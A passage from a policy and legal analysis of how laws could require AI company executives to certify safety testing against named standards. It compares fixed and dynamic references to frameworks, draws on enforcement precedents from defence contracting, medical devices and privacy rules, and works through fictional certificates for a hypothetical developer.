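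The success rates for the two networks aren't directly comparable, because the models came from different developers and the networks differed. But the later network was much harder, so a simple comparison would understate the progress. The AI Security Institute switched off the models' cyber safeguards for the December test, according to its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that no security team was defending the network and that a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. The result therefore does not prove that a member of the public could use the model to break into a real company.

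Version 1.0 of the NIST framework doesn't name the risk that a model could break into a hardened network without human help. Its security passage covers attacks on AI systems, such as poisoning their training data or stealing the model, and Measure 2.7 has companies evaluate the security of their own system. Nothing in the Core mentions a model that attacks other people's systems. A careful company would think of this risk anyway, and NIST's Generative AI Profile covers some of it. But an officer could truthfully certify that the company had applied all 72 of the Core's subcategories even if nobody had tested for this risk.

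The Code of Practice names large-scale cyberattacks but leaves the choice of test to the company. If a company chose a weakly defended network as its test in April, that test would not have shown whether its December model could get past better defences.

### The price of waiting for standards

In May 2023, the Commission first asked for standards to support the AI Act, and it wanted them by April 2025. CEN and CENELEC approved EN 18286 in July 2026, and it later became the first of these standards that the Commission cited. Most duties on high-risk systems were due to begin on 2 August 2026.

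In *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the official text of the Digital Omnibus on AI, the European Parliament and the Council delayed the duties on sensitive uses of AI, such as hiring, by 16 months, to 2 December 2027. They delayed the duties on AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover by a year, to 2 August 2028. The regulation took effect on 27 July, six days before the duties on hiring software would have started.

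Besides late standards, lawmakers in recital 40 blamed delays in setting up national authorities and in producing other guidance. They argued that starting on time would have raised companies' costs more than was justified. This is a reasonable concern for a small company, which would have had to work out for itself what "appropriate" accuracy or human oversight meant.

However, some products will escape the duties for much longer than 16 months. Under the amended Article 111, the Act's high-risk rules apply to a system already on the market only if its design changes significantly after the start date. If Ashdown launches its hiring software in November 2027, it can keep selling the same design to private employers for years without meeting those duties, and recital 39 confirms that new copies count as the same product. Systems intended for public authorities have to comply by August 2030.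 The delay therefore gives companies a reason to launch early and then avoid major changes, including some that would make the product safer.

The EU didn't have to wait for standards on high-risk systems, because providers can demonstrate compliance without them. It didn't wait with general-purpose models, whose providers have had legal duties since August 2025. That was easier to arrange, because only a few companies train such models, while thousands may sell high-risk systems. Even so, a legislature that wants executive certification should start the duty to certify on a fixed date. If the benchmark isn't ready by then, officers can certify which tests staff ran, and any legal benefit from conformity can start once it is.

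### Fixed editions and automatic updates

The simplest way to refer to a document is to name one edition. New York's Senate Bill 1169-B, on discrimination by high-risk AI systems, would require a company to have a risk-management programme that is reasonable in light of "version 1.0" of the NIST framework, "ISO 42001" or an equivalent. The bill went to the Assembly on 3 June 2026, according to BillTrack50's *NY S01169*.

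Naming version 1.0 lets legislators read the text before they vote, and lets officers, prosecutors and judges find out exactly which words applied on a given day. But when NIST publishes a successor, New York's law would still refer to the 2023 text until the legislature amended it. The reference to "ISO 42001" has no date, so a court would have to decide whether a later edition counts.

With a dynamic reference, each new edition of the document applies automatically. Texas law, for example, refers to the latest version of NIST's Generative AI Profile. This keeps the law as current as the document, but it also lets people outside the legislature change what the law requires.

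Constitutions limit this kind of delegation. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the US Supreme Court struck down a statute that let large coal producers and miners set wages and hours for other producers. State courts apply their own rules, and some have refused to enforce references to future editions of private codes. Referring to ISO's future editions is therefore riskier than referring to NIST's, because NIST is a public body. But a state that adopts NIST's future editions still lets a federal agency decide what the state's officers must certify.

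A person facing prosecution is also entitled to fair notice. American courts won't enforce a criminal statute if ordinary people have to guess what it prohibits, and Article 7 of the European Convention on Human Rights forbids punishment for conduct that was not an offence at the time. If a committee publishes a new edition on Monday, it would be unfair to prosecute an officer who signs on Tuesday without having read it. A transition period of several months would solve most of this problem, although the old text would apply in the meantime.

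Texas avoids the worst of these difficulties by using the latest version only in a defence. A company that misses an update may lose some protection, but the update doesn't create a new offence.

### Lists, the state of the art and expiry dates

A legislature can also let a regulator decide which documents count. Fryc observes that most American bills leave this question unanswered, whereas the New York bill would let the Attorney General select additional frameworks. They would have to be:

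- designed to manage AI risks;
- nationally or internationally recognised, and "consensus-driven";
- at least as stringent as version 1.0 of the NIST framework or ISO 42001.

A list gives officers certainty about what counts, and a public official checks each document before it has legal effect. Adding to the list is also faster than amending a statute. The New York criteria need work, though. It is hard to judge whether another framework is less stringent than one with no pass mark. Requiring consensus could also exclude the Code of Practice, which is newer and more specific than either named document, because its chairs did not need consensus. The Attorney General could add frameworks but not remove version 1.0, however outdated it became.

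Letting one official update the benchmark gives that official more power. The Reason Foundation's *New York’s RAISE Act expands executive power over AI* objected to an earlier version of the act because the Attorney General's broad discretion would make it difficult for the legislature to weigh in on evolving safety standards. A legislative veto would answer much of this objection. Under Article 97 of the EU AI Act, for example, the Commission's delegated acts take effect only if neither Parliament nor the Council objects within three months.

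A duty to follow the state of the art doesn't require a list of standards. The EU takes this approach in its ban on AI systems that generate intimate images of people without their consent, which has applied since 2 December 2026. Under Recital 12, a provider's safeguards are adequate if they match "state-of-the-art measures" and demonstrably prevent such images or make them sufficiently unlikely, so a provider can't justify weak safeguards by citing an outdated document.

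This is a sensible duty for a company but a poor thing for an officer to certify under oath. Suppose staff ran hacking tests using a copy of The Last Ones, and on 20 November 2026 an officer certified that the tests were "state-of-the-art". The AI Security Institute had finished testing GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy a week earlier but didn't publish the results until 1 December. Lawyers could argue for months about whether the certificate was false, and the officer could not have known the answer when signing.

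Finally, the law can set an expiry date for its recognition of an edition, so that someone has to decide regularly whether the document is still good enough. Recognition should lapse unless the regulator renews it. If the regulator is late, companies would lose the legal benefit of conformity, but their duties would continue. By contrast, the Commission's delegated powers under Article 97 last five years and then renew automatically unless Parliament or the Council objects. Automatic renewal is convenient for a power to make detailed rules, but it would let an outdated benchmark survive through neglect.

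### One certificate, two editions

Suppose a law names a testing standard, and in 2028 Halden AI releases a new model called Plover.

- **10 March:** Ruth Amadi, the chief executive, certifies that staff ran every test in the 2027 edition on the release version. This is true.
- **12 June:** The standards body publishes the 2028 edition, which adds an attack on a hardened network.
- **20 August:** Halden releases an update to Plover. Further training has made it much better at hacking. Staff repeated the 2027 tests but didn't run the new one.
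- **5 October:** Criminals use the updated Plover to break into a well-defended hospital network, and patients die.

The March certificate remains true however the law treats new editions, because it describes what staff had done by 10 March. The new edition doesn't require officers to sign again in June unless the law makes them certify continuing compliance. The table assumes that the law requires a new certificate before a company releases a materially changed model.

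| Remedy | Text that governs the August release | When Amadi must sign again |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed edition | The 2027 edition, until the legislature amends the law | August, against the 2027 edition |
| Dynamic reference, effective at once | The 2028 edition | August, against the 2028 edition |
| Dynamic reference with a six-month transition | Either edition | August, against either. From 12 December, new releases need the 2028 edition. |
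| Regulator's list, which replaces the 2027 edition with the 2028 one on 1 September | The 2027 edition | August, against the 2027 edition. From 1 September, new releases need the 2028 edition. |
| State of the art | No single text. The court asks which tests were the best available on 20 August, and the 2028 edition is evidence. | August, naming the tests |
| Expiry, with recognition of the 2027 edition ending on 30 June | None, if the regulator has not recognised the 2028 edition | August, naming the tests. If certificates expire with the edition, also by 30 June. |

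A court would judge Amadi's August certificate by the rules that applied when she signed it, so the October attack doesn't change which text applies. Under a fixed edition, a transition period or this regulator's list, she could truthfully certify conformity with the 2027 edition even though nobody had run the test most likely to reveal the danger. The victims could still argue in a civil case that a careful company would have run a test published ten weeks earlier.

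If the 2028 edition applied at once, Amadi could not truthfully certify conformity in August. Halden would have only ten weeks to prepare a hardened network, and the AI Security Institute needed five months to build Zero Energy. A rule like this could therefore delay a harmless update as easily as a dangerous one.

The choice of remedy matters much less if nobody has to sign a certificate in August. If certification were only annual, Amadi's next certificate would be due in March 2029, and until then Halden would be selling a model that no officer had certified. The New York bill would require a new report within six months of a "substantial change", which for Plover would be by 20 February 2029, more than four months after the attack.

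The law should require an executive to sign again when further training is followed by a change in test results, rather than rely on a new model name or version number. The newer version of Claude Mythos Preview that the AI Security Institute tested in May had kept its name, but it completed a second cyber range, Cooling Tower, that the earlier version had never solved.

For a certificate with personal penalties, a regulator's list of dated editions with expiry dates is probably the best choice. A drafter could write:

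> "A certificate must name an edition that the regulator lists on the date of signature. If the regulator lists none, the certificate must name every test that staff ran. A later edition does not make an earlier certificate false. A listing ends after 18 months unless the regulator renews it, and the regulator may end it sooner with 60 days' notice. The company's other duties continue when a listing ends. The company must repeat the tests before releasing a model that has had further training. An officer must sign a new certificate if any result differs from the last certified result by more than the margin in Schedule 1."

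## Officers who already attest to a named standard

Outside AI, American law already has officers sign statements that a regulator can check against a published document. In defence contracting, the government has also pursued organisations over claims it considered false, which provides some evidence of what makes such a case provable.

| Regime | Who signs | What the signer claims | Benchmark document | If the claim is false |
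|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defence contracts | The senior official responsible for compliance | The company has implemented every applicable security requirement and will keep doing so | NIST SP 800-171, Revision 2 | Up to three times the government's loss, plus a penalty for each false claim. Prison for a deliberate lie. |
| Medical devices | A named person at the manufacturer | The device conforms to the listed standards | Standards that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has recognised | The FDA can reject the declaration. Falsifying one is a crime. |
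| Government software | The chief executive, or an employee who can bind the company | The company consistently follows the listed development practices | A government form based on NIST SP 800-218 | Prison for a deliberate lie |
| California privacy | A member of executive management | The company completed its audit or risk assessments, and the information submitted is true | The state's own regulations | Up to four years in prison for perjury |

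### A score out of 110

The defence rules protect sensitive but unclassified information on contractors' computers through a programme called Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC). The "certification" in its name is a conformity certificate from outside assessors, not the officer's statement.

The officer's part is the affirmation. Under eCFR's *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) Program* (2024), the online text of the federal rules, an "affirming official" attests that the company "has implemented and will maintain implementation of all applicable CMMC security requirements". The official does this after every assessment and once a year in between. If the official misses a year, the assessment lapses, according to the Department of War's *About CMMC*. (The Defense Department now uses that name.)

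SP 800-171 comes from NIST, like the AI Risk Management Framework, but it contains 110 security requirements that a company can fail. A company starts with 110 points and loses some for each requirement it has not met:

- 42 requirements cost five points each, because a company that neglects one could let an attacker exploit the network or steal information.
- 14 cost three points, because the damage would be more confined.
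- 51 cost one point.
- Two, on multi-factor authentication and encryption, cost three or five points, depending on how much the company has done.
- The last one, a written security plan, has no points value. Without a plan, nobody can complete the assessment.

A company with a plan and nothing else would score minus 203.

A company can pass conditionally with a score of at least 88 if every requirement it has missed is worth one point, with one exception for encryption. It must then meet the missing requirements within 180 days. A company that scores 100 because it missed ten one-point requirements can therefore usually pass, but one that scores 105 because it missed a single five-point requirement can't.

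In scoring, assessors count a requirement as met if the company is properly correcting a temporary deficiency, or if the security plan describes a permanent exception. An official can therefore truthfully affirm full implementation when a layman would say something is missing. Anyone who borrows this system should require the officer to list those exceptions.

Before the assessment starts, the company must also define which systems are in scope. The rules require it to include systems that handle the information and systems that protect those systems. The rules also fix the edition of the standard, so officers still affirm against Revision 2, although NIST published Revision 3 in May 2024.

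### MORSECORP's two scores

MORSECORP, a contractor in Cambridge, Massachusetts, worked for the Army and the Air Force. In January 2021 it reported a score of 104. In July 2022 an outside consultant told the company that its real score was minus 142. MORSECORP left the 104 in the government's database until June 2023, three months after it received a subpoena.

The Justice Department's *Defense Contractor MORSECORP Inc. Agrees to Pay $4.6 Million* records that the company admitted all this when it agreed to pay. According to the law firm Foley & Lardner (2025), the consultant found that MORSECORP had left 78 per cent of the requirements unimplemented.

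The two scores are 246 points apart on a 313-point scale. Honest assessors might disagree about a few requirements, but not about most of them. MORSECORP could have argued that it had made a mistake until July 2022, when the consultant's message gave it good reason to think the number was wrong. The company still left the number in place after that.

Foley & Lardner also notes that the settlement does not indicate any breach of protected information. The government recovered money because the claim about safeguards was false, without waiting for an attacker to exploit the gaps. Legislators want an AI certificate to allow the same kind of enforcement before harm occurs, since the harm they fear most may happen only once.

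The case is a limited model for executive certification because the company paid, rather than an officer, and the false score predated the affirmations, which began with the programme's first phase in November 2025. There seems to be no public case over a false affirmation yet.

It was also a civil case under the False Claims Act, which covers people who act with reckless disregard for the truth as well as those who lie. A prosecutor who charges an officer with a deliberate false statement has to prove more than recklessness.

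### The right system and the right date

A score can be false because it describes something other than the systems it is meant to cover. Georgia Tech reported a campus-wide score of 98 in December 2020. The government alleged that the university had no campus-wide IT system and had scored a "fictitious" environment rather than any system that would hold the protected information. It also alleged that a laboratory doing sensitive cyber-defence research had failed to run anti-virus software until December 2021.

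The university's research corporation settled for $875,000, according to the Justice Department's *Georgia Tech Research Corporation Agrees to Pay $875,000*. No court decided whether the allegations were true. If they were, the scope alone made the score false, even if staff added up the points correctly.

The date of a score also matters. LOGZONE, a logistics company in Alabama, gave itself a perfect 110 in October 2021. Government assessors scored it at minus 170 in February 2024. In its account of the settlement, Arnold & Porter's *Not So Perfect* (2026) says the assessment came less than four months after the company's own score, but these dates are 28 months apart.

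A company's security could deteriorate in that time, so the second score alone does not prove that the first was false when LOGZONE reported it. But the government alleged that important safeguards had been missing since May 2021. LOGZONE paid $507,144, twice the restitution. It also settled without any finding of liability, according to the Justice Department's *Alabama Defense Contractor Agrees to Pay $507,144*.

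### Charges against a manager

Prosecutors have charged one manager personally over claims of this kind. In December 2025 a grand jury indicted Danielle Hillmer, a former senior manager at a Virginia contractor, on charges of fraud and obstructing federal audits, according to the Justice Department's *Senior Manager for Government Contractor Charged in Cybersecurity Fraud Scheme* (2025). The contractor sold a cloud platform to the Army and other agencies, and the benchmark was FedRAMP, the government's security programme for cloud services, rather than SP 800-171.

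Prosecutors allege that official documents described controls such as multi-factor authentication as "fully implemented" when they were not. They also allege that an employee repeatedly warned Hillmer and that an outside firm told her the company had not properly implemented more than 100 controls and other requirements.

In *United States of America v. Danielle Hillmer*, Hillmer asked the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia to make prosecutors list the alleged false statements and identify every control involved. The court refused. Prosecutors had already identified the documents and five families of controls, and had handed over the outside firm's report and the company's own spreadsheets tracking the controls it had implemented.

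The ruling is about how specific the charges are and does not decide whether Hillmer is guilty. It still shows drafters how a numbered list of controls helps the defence as well as the prosecution. Hillmer's lawyers argued that five families, containing about 67 controls, were still too many to prepare for. Lawyers defending an officer who had certified only that a company "aligns with NIST" would have much less detail to prepare from.

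### The dispute over outside assessors

Contractors currently assess themselves. From 10 November 2026, many would have needed a conformity certificate from an outside assessor, but the Department of War suspended that requirement in July. *Forging the Arsenal of Freedom* (2026), published by the department, attributes the suspension to the cost, which it says was driving innovative companies out of defence work. The government still carries out some assessments itself.

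By September the department had received more than 1,100 industry responses, and over half supported the pause, according to SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026). This is weak evidence that outside assessments weren't worth the money, since most respondents would have had to pay for them.

Matthew Travis replied that there is "absolutely no substitute for third-party verification" and that self-assessment had already failed. He heads the Cyber AB, which accredits the assessors and depends on the programme he is defending. But MORSECORP's case supports him. Its false score stayed in the database for 29 months, and nobody knows how many other false scores are still there.

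Liability can make up for some of the missing checks, because it gives insiders a reason to report problems, though only problems that someone inside has noticed. MORSECORP's whistleblower received $851,000, and two former members of Georgia Tech's cybersecurity team shared $201,250. Shumaker's *DOJ's $2 Million Honeywell Settlement* warns businesses that employees, auditors, consultants and government assessors can all expose a gap between what a company claims and what it does.

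### How the FDA recognises standards

A company that wants to sell a medical device in the United States often has to give the FDA evidence about it first. Under section 514(c) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, it can replace some of this evidence with a declaration that the device conforms to a recognised standard. Recognition works like this:

1. **Request.** Anyone can ask the FDA to recognise a standard. The agency has 60 days to answer and must give reasons.
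2. **Decision.** The FDA recognises all of the standard, part of it or none.
3. **Publication.** The agency announces recognitions in the Federal Register. Its public database gives the edition and identifies any parts that it does not recognise.
4. **Replacement.** When a new edition appears, the FDA usually accepts declarations to either edition for a transition period.
5. **Withdrawal.** The FDA can withdraw recognition by publishing a notice if the standard is no longer appropriate.

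Congress created this system in 1997, so there is a precedent for something close to the regulator's list of dated editions that would suit AI certificates. Partial recognition is especially useful because a regulator can accept a standard's testing methods without endorsing the rest. For AI, a regulator could recognise the Code of Practice's incident deadlines and leave out its provisions on "healthy risk culture".

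A named person signs the declaration, which identifies the device, the standards and any options the manufacturer chose. The FDA expects the manufacturer to have finished testing by then. The agency must accept the declaration unless the data don't demonstrate conformity or the standard doesn't apply to the device. It can ask for the data at any time, and the manufacturer must keep them for at least two years or the device's expected life, whichever is longer.

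A recognised standard can let the company set its own risk limit. The FDA recognises ISO 14971, a risk management standard for medical devices that lets manufacturers set their own criteria for acceptable risk, much as ISO/IEC 42001 does for companies that use it. This is less of a problem for devices because a declaration of conformity replaces only part of the evidence. The FDA also makes the final decision itself where the law requires its permission to sell a device.

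Falsifying a declaration, or refusing to hand over the data, is a prohibited act under section 301(x). The maximum sentence is normally one year in prison, or three if the person intended to defraud or mislead. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court held that an executive with the power to prevent a violation of this Act can be guilty of a misdemeanour without having known about it. It is less clear whether that applies to a false declaration, since a court could well decide that a document cannot be "falsified" by accident.

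Prosecutions for false declarations seem to be very rare, and the FDA more often rejects the evidence. In February 2024 it warned manufacturers that some outside laboratories were supplying results that were fabricated or copied from other companies' submissions. A manufacturer that trusted such a laboratory could sign a false declaration in good faith. An AI executive who relies on an outside evaluator faces the same risk, and should ask for the raw results as well as the summary.

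### The software form that became optional

In September 2022, the White House's Office of Management and Budget told federal agencies to use software only from producers that attested to secure development practices. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published the attestation form in March 2024. It was based on SP 800-218, NIST's Secure Software Development Framework, and the chief executive or an authorised employee had to sign it.

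SP 800-218 is a set of recommended practices, so the government had to turn it into statements that someone could sign. Some of these statements are easier to check than others. Signers attested that the company enforced multi-factor authentication in the environments where it built the software, which an inspector could check in an afternoon. But a company could do very little and still defend two of the other statements, that it made a "good-faith effort" to maintain trusted supply chains for source code and that it tracked the origin of components "to the greatest extent feasible".

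A company that couldn't attest to a practice could explain what it did instead and give the agency a plan for fixing the gap. It could also submit an assessment by an approved outside organisation in place of the signature. The form had no score. It included a warning to signers about the federal false-statements law, under which a deliberate lie can lead to five years in prison.

Very few people could have caught such a lie. In January 2025, President Biden ordered changes that would have required companies to supply supporting evidence and the cybersecurity agency to check a sample of the forms. President Trump cancelled those changes that June. In January 2026, the Office of Management and Budget withdrew the requirement for the form altogether, arguing that it had put paperwork ahead of real security. Agencies may still ask for the form, and a signer who lies on it still risks prosecution,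 though no one appears to have been prosecuted for doing so.

The government ended the form before anyone had tested the claims, so its short life is poor evidence about attestation in general. But it suggests that an attestation without checks is hard to defend once companies complain about the cost.

### Perjury under California's privacy rules

California's privacy regulations took effect in January 2026. Companies whose use of personal information poses a significant risk to people's privacy must assess that risk, and some must also have a yearly cybersecurity audit. The executive who certifies this work must be directly responsible for the company's compliance with that part of the rules and know enough to give accurate information. The first filings are due on 1 April 2028, and smaller companies have another year or two to file their first audit certification, so there is no enforcement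 to learn from yet.

For an audit under these rules, an executive certifies that the company completed it, that the information submitted is true and correct, and that the company made no attempt to influence the auditor. For risk assessments, the executive certifies that the company carried them out and that the information about them is true. An executive could therefore truthfully certify that an audit was completed even if it found very poor security. Kelley Kronenberg, a law firm that sells advice on the rules, describes a much broader duty when it tells executives that they will certify that their company's "data practices comply with California law".

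The regulations do not prescribe one framework for the audit. They deal with the auditor's methods and the contents of the audit separately:

- **Methods.** The auditor must use procedures that the auditing profession accepts. The regulations give examples of suitable sources: the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, ISACA (an association of IT auditors) and ISO.
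- **Contents.** The auditor works from the state's own list of 18 kinds of safeguard, such as encryption, access controls and incident response, and examines those that apply to the company.
- **Existing audits.** A company can reuse an audit it commissioned for another purpose, such as one based on version 2.0 of NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, if it meets all of California's requirements or the company fills the gaps.

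California therefore lets companies use well-known frameworks but sets the requirements itself. The same approach would suit AI, where a company with an ISO/IEC 42001 audit could submit it along with tests of the release version.

Kelley Kronenberg also warns that an executive can commit perjury through negligence. That is doubtful, because California's Penal Code defines perjury as wilfully stating something material that the person knows to be false. But the warning has some basis in section 125, which treats an unqualified statement of something the signer does not know to be true as one the signer knows to be false. An honest but mistaken belief would probably still be a defence. An executive who signs without checking would be in a much weaker position, as would any officer signing under the kind of oath that Senate Bill 1047 once contained. The simplest protection is to state what the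 signer checked and who supplied the rest.

### The "suitable, recognized" framework in financial reporting

US securities law specifies a benchmark more loosely. Management of a listed company must assess its internal control over financial reporting every year, using a "suitable, recognized" control framework. The Securities and Exchange Commission does not prescribe one, but the body behind the framework must have followed due process, including wide distribution for public comment, and management must name the framework it used. Most American companies use the one from COSO, a group of accounting and finance associations. When the Commission adopted the rule in 2003, it said a suitable framework must be free from bias, allow reasonably consistent measurement, leave out nothing that would change the conclusion, and be relevant to the subject. The NIST AI framework would easily pass the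 due-process test, but two assessors using it could reach very different results. The Commission also barred management from calling its controls effective if it has found even one material weakness. An AI law that let companies choose their framework would need a similar rule, because companies would otherwise look for the framework most likely to produce a favorable conclusion.

### What made the claims provable

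Four features common to the defence cases helped the government. The requirements were numbered, so both sides could identify what was missing. A scoring rule showed how serious the gap was. The rules defined which systems the claim covered. A consultant, an insider or a government assessor could check the claim. The documents available for AI have some of these features.

| Feature | ISO/IEC 42001 | EN 18286 | NIST AI framework | EU Code of Practice |
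|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numbered requirements | Yes, but companies can exclude controls if they give reasons | Yes | 72 numbered outcomes, none of them compulsory | Yes, though many depend on the company's judgement |
| Scoring rule | No | No | No | No |
| Defined scope | Yes, but the company chooses it | Yes, a list of AI systems | No | Yes, each model with systemic risk |
| Someone able to check | An auditor, if the company hires one | National authorities, though most providers assess themselves first | Nobody with an official role | The AI Office, which can demand documents and test models |

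The Code comes closest, mainly because the AI Office can examine the model as well as the paperwork. The NIST framework is furthest away, even though NIST also wrote the document at issue in the MORSECORP case.

A scoring rule, which all four lack, would help a regulator decide how to respond to a false certificate, though it isn't needed to prove the certificate false. Suppose Halden AI sends its framework to the AI Office three days late and also skips the cyberattack tests on the release version of Tern. Either departure from the Code would make a certificate of full conformity equally false. If the law gave the late filing a weight of one and the skipped tests a weight of five, a regulator could respond to each in proportion, and a company could not hide a serious failure among trivial ones.

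Those weights would be hard to choose. The Pentagon could base its weights on long experience of how attackers get into networks, but nobody has comparable experience of which precautions prevent an AI catastrophe. A rough scale would still be better than none, provided the officer also lists each failure separately.

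## Writing the certificate and checking that it is true

Anyone drafting a certification duty has seven choices to make, in this order: the model and period the certificate covers, the document and edition it refers to, the requirements, the inquiry the signer must make, the exceptions the signer must list, the state of mind that makes a false statement criminal, and what the company gains by conforming.

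They are easier to judge against a concrete case. On 12 March 2029, the fictional Halden AI plans to release a model called Curlew. Version 6 of Halden's published framework, dated 1 March, requires staff to finish 12 evaluations before any release. It also forbids releasing a model that completes 3 or more of 20 simulated network attacks. On the morning of the release:

- Staff have finished 11 of the 12 evaluations.
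- In the twelfth, which tests whether Curlew gives useful help with biological weapons, outside biologists have marked only 140 of its 400 answers.
- Curlew has completed 2 of the 20 network attacks. One more would have stopped the release.

### The seven choices

The certificate should identify the exact model file by its hash, because a model can change while its name stays the same. A hash is a short code that anyone with the file can compute, and it changes if even one parameter changes. The certificate should also describe the safeguards around the model, because the same file may be far more dangerous without them. A certificate for one release should cover everything up to signing. The law should also require a signature before significant internal use, because staff may use a model for months before the public does.

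The document needs a title, an edition and a date. If the company wrote it, the officer should attach it, along with the version in force when testing began, because a company can rewrite its own framework after seeing the results.

The requirements should be a numbered list of things a company can fail to do, with the important verbs defined. Halden's staff have "run" all 12 evaluations, meaning that Curlew has answered every question. An officer could truthfully certify that the evaluations were run, and most readers would assume somebody had looked at the answers. An evaluation should count as finished only when staff or outside experts have marked every answer and the people deciding on the release have seen the result.

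The law should also prescribe a minimum inquiry, or officers will sign after reading a one-page summary. It could require the officer, in the week before signing, to read every required result, check the number of results against the framework, and ask the head of testing what is unfinished and who objects to the release. The officer should keep a dated record of the answers. Germer (2026) argues in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI* that oversight begins too late without records made at the time and truly independent verification. A log from 10 March is much better evidence than an account Halden's lawyers put together after an accident.

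Officers should have to list every unmet requirement, not only the "material" ones, because otherwise they decide which failures the public hears about. They can add a note explaining why they consider a failure minor. But even a complete list of exceptions would omit the network-attack result, because 2 is below the limit of 3. The law should therefore require officers to report every result next to its limit.

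Twenty attempts is a small sample. If each attempt is an independent trial and Curlew's true success rate is 10 per cent, as the result suggests, a second round of 20 would reach the limit about 32 per cent of the time. If the true rate is 20 per cent, Curlew still had about a one in five chance of passing.

The July 2026 text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in Congress, shows how a rule about the signer's state of mind can be too weak. It prohibits a developer from "knowingly" making an inaccurate statement in its report on a new model, then exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. The exemption adds very little, because a developer that knows a statement is inaccurate can hardly be making it in good faith. But a company whose executives never asked whether the evaluations were finished would probably not have broken the rule.

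Two separate penalties would work better. Signing a statement the officer knows is false should be a crime, and American courts already treat deliberately avoiding the truth as a form of knowledge. An officer who skips the required inquiry should pay a civil fine, even if the certificate turns out to be true. An investigator can prove the second violation from the officer's calendar and the access records for the test results, without proving what the officer was thinking.

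The last choice is what the company gains by conforming, such as a presumption that it took reasonable care. This choice should not affect whether the certificate is true.

If Halden insisted on releasing Curlew that day, Ruth Amadi, its chief executive, could truthfully sign this:

> "The release version of Curlew is the file with the hash in Schedule 1, used with the safeguards described there. Version 6 of Halden's framework, attached, requires 12 evaluations of that version, and staff finished 11. Schedule 2 gives each result, the limit Halden set for it, and every change to that limit since testing began. Evaluation 12, on biological weapons, is unfinished because nobody has marked 260 of the 400 answers. Between 6 and 11 March 2029 I read every result and asked the head of testing what was unfinished and who objected to the release. Schedule 3 records the replies. I do not certify that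 the remaining risk is acceptable."

A true certificate doesn't make the release lawful. If the law requires Halden to follow its own framework, Amadi would be signing an admission that the company broke the law, which gives her a strong reason to wait until the biologists finish.

### Three shorter certificates

Suppose Amadi signs a shorter certificate instead. Halden's management system meets every requirement of ISO/IEC 42001, but its scope covers only the business interface, not the division that trains and tests models. Where a certificate refers to a list of exceptions, the list reads "None".

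| Certificate | Verdict | Evidence | Who could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| "We conform to ISO/IEC 42001" | True, for the business interface | The scope statement, the statement of applicability and the full audit report | The certification body, or a regulator that can demand the records |
| "We followed our framework for this model except as listed" | False | Version 6 of the framework and the evaluation log | An auditor or regulator with access to the log, or any employee who has seen it |
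| "Catastrophic risk is acceptably low" | Nobody can decide | No agreed measure exists | Nobody, though an investigator might find out whether Amadi believed it |

The ISO claim is true only because Halden drew the scope narrowly. If the scope had included model testing, the unfinished evaluation would probably have violated clause 8, which requires a company to carry out its plans. The claim gives the public no information about Curlew, although anyone reading it on the day of the release would naturally think it did.

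The claim about the framework is the most useful of the three because only this claim can get Amadi into trouble. An investigator would count the evaluations that version 6 requires, ask for 12 results, and find one missing. To make the claim true, Amadi only has to replace "None" with a description of the unfinished evaluation.

More testing wouldn't settle the claim about catastrophic risk, because experts could still honestly disagree about the results. But the unfinished evaluation matters if Amadi claims to have reached a careful judgement, because she would have reached it without the main evidence on one of the worst dangers.

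### Annual audits in Illinois

Illinois enacted Senate Bill 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, in 2026. (It is separate from Senate Bill 3444, the state's liability bill.) According to the law firm Cooley, Illinois is the first US state to require annual independent audits of frontier developers. The requirement applies to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that develop models trained with more than 10^26 operations. It begins on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies, whichever is later.

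The auditor decides whether the company has "substantially complied" with the act, assesses its internal controls, and identifies material deviations from the act's requirements. The act requires the company to follow its own published framework, so the auditor would need to look at Halden's 12 evaluations. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and give the report to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency.

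Halden finished 11 of 12 evaluations, and an auditor might well call that substantial compliance, even though the missing one is on biological weapons. But Amadi's claim to have followed the framework without exception would still be false. An officer therefore can't rely on a favourable audit opinion to support an unqualified certificate.

An annual audit may also come long after a release. If Halden's auditors arrive in December 2029, the public will have been using Curlew for nine months. The certificate has the advantage of requiring someone to check before release.

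Cooley warns companies that audit reports could become "roadmaps for regulators", and advises them to review the role of legal privilege in the process. Companies are entitled to confidential legal advice, but if an officer cites an audit as a reason for signing, the law should require them to hand over the report.

### Licensed verifiers under the FRONTIER Act

The July text of the FRONTIER Act would require large frontier developers to have a yearly outside audit. Very large ones would also need assessments by an independent verification organisation licensed by the Department of Commerce.

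| | Illinois audit | FRONTIER Act audit | FRONTIER Act verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies covered | Annual revenue above $500 million | Over three years, revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Over three years, revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development |
| How often | Yearly | Yearly | At least every six months |
| Measured against | The Illinois act, which includes the duty to follow the company's own framework | The company's own framework | Whether safeguards are adequate for a model's benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk |
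| Would the reviewer report Curlew's unfinished evaluation? | Yes, if material | Yes, if material | Yes, if it makes the safeguards or the evidence for them inadequate |
| Would the reviewer ask whether 3 attacks in 20 is a sensible limit? | Not as part of checking compliance | Not as part of checking compliance | Yes |

The last two rows reflect a distinction in *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI). Compliance assurance establishes whether a company follows its framework, while adequacy assurance establishes whether the framework is good enough. If Halden set its limit at 18 attacks, it could pass every compliance audit and still fail an adequacy assessment.

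Verifiers would report to the government and the company at the same time. The company would have 14 days to describe what it will do about any recommendations, and the verifier would then have seven days to give an opinion on whether that is enough. If a verifier later decided that a favourable finding no longer held, it would have seven days to say so. If the biologists marked Curlew's remaining answers in April and found detailed help with a weapon, a verifier that learned of this could not wait until the next regular report to raise it. A verifier that judged a catastrophe imminent would have to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

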